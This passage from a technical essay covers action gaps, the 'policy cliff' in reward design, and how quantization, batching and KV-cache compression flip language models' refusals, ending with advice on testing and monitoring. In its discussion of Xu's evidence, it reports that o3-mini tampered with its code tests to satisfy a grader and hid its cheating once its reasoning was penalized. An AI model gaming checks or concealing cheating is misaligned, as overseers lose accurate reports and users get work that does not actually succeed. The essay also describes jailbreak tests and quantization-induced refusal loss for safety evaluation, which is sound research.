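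Suppose the expense assistant has to clear 500 claims that look like duplicates. One plan deletes them permanently, and the other moves them to an archive. The assistant scores each plan by its estimated chance of finishing on time. Deleting scores 0.801 and archiving scores 0.800, with a rounding error of at most 0.001. Judged by the score alone, the wrong choice lowers the chance of finishing on time by at most 0.002.

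But suppose there is a 2% chance that the claims are not duplicates. On the same scale, having to restore them from the archive would reduce a plan's value by 0.01, while losing them would reduce it by 0.5. The expected reduction is then 0.0002 for archiving and 0.010 for deleting, so the plans are really worth 0.7998 and 0.791. Deleting is worse by 0.0088, more than four times the supposed limit. More precise arithmetic would not help, because the assistant would then choose deletion every time.

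The bound also does not identify which option the system will pick. An owner needs to know this to predict the system's behaviour, even when both options are equally good.

### The action gap

Changing a reward can cause the same jump. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the system can expect afterwards if it acts optimally. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

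The action gap in a state is the value of the best action minus the value of the next best. It is the margin when the scores are action values, so the 2*e* rule applies. If every action value has an error of at most *e*, the gap shrinks by at most 2*e*, so the chosen action can change only in states where the gap is 2*e* or less.

A small change in the reward can move action values much further, because it recurs at every step. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses the standard result that changing every reward by at most r moves the action values by at most r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With r = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the values can move by 0.1, so the preferred action could change in any state where the top two values differ by up to 0.2. Losses add up in the same way. A system that gives up at most 2e at each step can lose up to 2e/(1 − γ) in total, after discounting, which is 0.2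 for e = 0.001 and the same γ.

The gap also shows where gradual change is safe. Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, study systems whose rewards and surroundings drift over time. They prove that while the smallest gap across all states stays above a fixed positive level, small drifts leave every best action unchanged, but the best action can switch where the gap is zero. In a large system, the smallest gap may belong to an irrelevant state, so they suggest counting only the states the system visits. Before changing a reward, a designer can likewise list the visited states whose gaps are small enough for the change to reverse.

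### The policy cliff

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Xu proves that when several actions tie for best, a small change in the reward does not always lead to a small change in the optimal policy.

The simplest case has one decision and two actions. Suppose a short answer and a long answer both earn a reward of 1, and the tie rule picks the short one. If the designer raises the reward for the long answer to 1 + ε, the long answer becomes the only optimal choice for any ε above zero. A policy that picks at random between tied actions also jumps, from 50% long answers to 100%. The best achievable reward rises by only ε, so the loss bound holds even though the behaviour has reversed.

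With many decisions in a row, changing one reward also changes the values of earlier actions, which could disturb the tie. Xu avoids this by working backwards. The proof raises the value of one tied action by ε and leaves the values of the other tied actions alone. It then calculates the reward that would produce exactly these values:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state),

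where Q(s, a) is the value of action *a* in state *s*. This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, so it approaches the original as ε shrinks, but the chosen action stays different.

The proof assumes that the discount factor is below 1, that the sets of states and actions are compact (roughly, closed and bounded), and that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously. A language model with a length limit meets the last two conditions because it has finitely many tokens and possible texts. The exact tie is harder to satisfy. If one action is strictly best in every state, a small enough change in the reward does not change a language model's optimal policy. Xu argues that ties are common in practice, because when the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, every line of reasoning that reaches the answer gets the same reward.

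Most of Xu's evidence on language models comes from other teams' experiments, which Xu reinterprets. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with the tests for its code when the grader checked only whether the tests passed, and attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%. In a related experiment, researchers penalized signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning, and the model then solved more tasks honestly but hid most of its remaining cheating. In another study, training on reasoning raised the share of maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%.

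These results show that models exploit what a reward leaves out, but they don't show that tiny changes cause jumps, because replacing a grader is a large change. As an example of a tie-breaking reward, Xu also cites a penalty of 0.0003 per token by which an answer misses its target length. But an answer that misses by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, almost a third of the reward for being correct.

Xu's own experiment comes closer to a test. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general requests. Slightly changing the safety reward model led to large differences on several benchmarks, and so did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. However, training is noisy, and Xu notes that two runs commonly differ even without such changes. Repeating the training several times with each reward would show how much of the difference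 the reward caused. The theorem also describes optimal policies, while real training starts from an existing model and stops before reaching an optimum.

### Smoothing the policy with randomness

A designer can remove the jump by rewarding the policy for being random. Entropy regularization adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. The optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than r, the total variation between the old and new policies in any state is at most

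r / (2α(1 − γ)).

For a single decision between two actions, the policy picks the better one this often:

| Action gap | No entropy reward | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 73.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.995% | 73.1% |

However, the policy sometimes picks an action with a lower estimated value. With α = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, it does so 27% of the time, for an average loss of 0.027. A smaller α reduces this loss but makes the policy more sensitive to reward changes. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5,000 times r, so it guarantees nothing once rewards change by 0.0002. Xu adds that a more random language model may produce more fabricated content if the reward penalizes fabrication too weakly.

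Smooth probabilities make it easier to predict how often a model takes each action, but not which action it takes on a given run. With α = 0.1, the assistant would delete the 500 claims about half the time. If an operator trains a model this way and then serves it with greedy decoding, the jump returns.

### Do safety tests carry over to another configuration?

Developers often test whether a model refuses harmful requests in one numerical configuration, while users run it in another. A refusal usually depends on the first few tokens of the reply, so a different token there can change the whole answer.

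Changing only the batch size rarely changes whether a model refuses a request. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) initially found that automated safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for labels on ordinary questions. A manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 suspected safety changes, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. The rest were mostly scoring mistakes, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. Across 15 models, the automated rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and safety labels changed about as often as labels on ordinary questions. Models whose text changed more with batch size also changed their refusals more often.

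Kadadekar then reran 55 of the suspicious cases on one H100 setup. Standard kernels changed 22 labels and batch-invariant kernels changed none, which is good evidence that the batch caused those 22 changes. A separate test of whether it matters which requests share a batch found no overall effect. But the test could not have detected a shift smaller than about 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

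Quantization has larger effects. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave three models 562 harmful requests and forced each reply to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer. A judge model then labelled whether the rest of the reply complied. The table compares the quantized copies with the BF16 originals.

| Model and weights | Change in harmful replies (percentage points) | Labels that changed |
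|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit | +0.7 | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | −1.2 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, 8-bit | −1.2 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | +6.2 | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.0 | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | −1.6 | 8.0% |

Only the increase for 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant. The estimate from human labels is 19.4 points, with a wide 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

In a second test, the models chose their own opening words in reply to 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to avoid a refusal. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them in BF16 and 34.8% in 4 bits. The 4-bit copy's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style was also 5.7 percentage points higher, so it does not seem to have become better at recognizing harm.

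Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors in the weights, or replacing them with random noise of equal size, shifted the results in both directions, averaging near zero. Adding the real errors with their signs reversed moved both estimates the opposite way. The direction of the shift seems to depend on the particular pattern of errors, although six random versions per model give only a rough comparison. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, produced no significant shift in either model, so a test of one 4-bit copy may not apply to another.

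Quantization can also make refusals more sensitive to the batch. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, sent 520 harmful requests to SmolLM2-1.7B in two batch orders. Between the two orders, the refusal label changed for one request in FP16 and for 35 in an 8-bit format that rounds both the weights and the intermediate values. But switching from FP16 to the 8-bit format raised the refusal rate by a similar amount in both orders (9.2 and 10.0 points). In their multiple-choice tests, the results of a 4-bit format that rounds only the weights barely depended on the batch.

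Abbas and colleagues estimate that the 4-bit format raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points across eight small models. A keyword detector showed refusals falling by 4.7 points, but part of that drop was detector error. At 8 bits, only SmolLM2-1.7B changed significantly, and it refused more.

Some safety checks give nearly the same results when a model runs at lower numerical precision. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examines a model's internal vectors for signs that someone has removed its safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the readings changed by at most 4.4% between the FP16, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. A modified model that the check rated "critical" in FP16 kept that rating in 4-bit. The evidence is reassuring but limited, since it covers only two models.

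### Predicting rates and predicting single acts

A test in one configuration can predict how often a model will refuse in another without predicting which requests it will refuse. When Llama-3.2-3B ran in 8 bits instead of BF16, about 57 of Kaya's 562 labels changed. Roughly 25 replies became harmful and 32 stopped being harmful, so the number of harmful replies fell by only about seven. Using the BF16 results to predict the 8-bit ones would have given a harmful-reply rate 1.2 percentage points too high, but the wrong label for about one request in ten.

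An overall refusal rate can hide even more changes in individual decisions when the key-value cache is compressed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusals on 320 harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral-8x7B's refusal rate rose slightly, from 37.5% to 38.4%, but 15.8% of its original refusals (about 19 requests) turned into compliance, while about 22 other requests became refusals. In Gemma-2-9B, only 0.4% of refusals turned into compliance at 4 bits. At 2 bits, refusal rates collapsed in both models.

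Rates carry over to a new configuration when changes in opposite directions cancel, but not when most changes go the same way, as in 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B. Cancelling doesn't help with single acts, because a flip that saves one customer's records does not undo a flip that makes an agent delete another's. To predict a single act, an engineer needs either bit-identical scores or a margin larger than any change the new configuration could cause.

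### Requiring a lead before an irreversible act

*When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) applies the 2*e* rule to cases where people change an application to get a better decision. If the changed application gets that decision by a large enough margin, quantizing the model cannot reverse it.

For an irreversible act, the required lead should also cover any extra expected harm h that the score leaves out, so the lead should exceed 2e + h. In the duplicate-claims example, 2e is 0.002 and h is 0.0098, so deleting would need a lead of more than 0.0118. Deleting leads by only 0.001, so the assistant archives the claims. The drawback of this rule is that the assistant will sometimes archive claims it could safely have deleted, or wait for a person's approval. Like any tie rule, it also moves the jump, here to a lead of 0.0118.

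The rule's main weakness is that a wrong score can still have a large margin. If the assistant mistakes a folder of unpaid claims for duplicates, it might score deleting at 0.95 and archiving at 0.60, a lead of 0.35 that easily passes the test. The rule also depends on an estimate of h and a complete list of irreversible acts.

The engineer also has to measure the margin at the point where the model makes the choice. Suppose a language model begins its plan with "delete" instead of "archive" at a margin of 0.02 nats. When it writes the name of the deletion tool 200 tokens later, that name may lead by 9 nats, because the model has already written that it will delete. A check at the tool call would miss the earlier near-tie. Scoring the complete plans separately before acting avoids this problem but takes more computation.

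### Testing and monitoring the deployed system

Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the model, batch setting and kernels that users will actually get, and including ordinary questions for comparison. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. A service with three GPU types, two number formats and three typical batch sizes has 18. Unless the service runs batch-invariant kernels, the tests also cover only some of the batches that occur in use. The original developer also can't test every copy, since other people often make the 4-bit versions.

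A change of format, kernel or GPU should be followed by a test that compares results on the same prompts before and after. If about 10% of labels change, 400 prompts are enough to measure the shift in the rate to within about 3 percentage points, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 3,800. Checking the average likelihood of the model's text takes less work, but it can miss a change in refusals. When Kaya added only half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the likelihood hardly changed (by 0.005 nats per token), but compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points.

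An engineer can make the new test more sensitive by choosing prompts on which the old configuration had small margins. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) found that flips from quantization in image classifiers were concentrated near the original model's decision boundary, and proposed a separate flip rate for that region. Testing only small-margin prompts gives early warning but overstates the overall flip rate. It can also miss large changes elsewhere, so the engineer should add some randomly chosen prompts.

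Between tests, the service can log the margins of its important choices and send the choices with the smallest margins to a reviewer. Storing a few scores takes little space, but reviewing the choices takes time, and most near-ties turn out to be harmless. In Chu and colleagues' strictest setting for Llama-3.1-8B, the server checked about 39 steps for every flip. A rise in the number of small margins may also just mean that users are asking harder questions.

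Small margins show where rounding could change a choice, but they don't show where the model is confidently wrong or where the software is faulty, as with Claude's compiler bug. The reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of irreversible actions with large margins.
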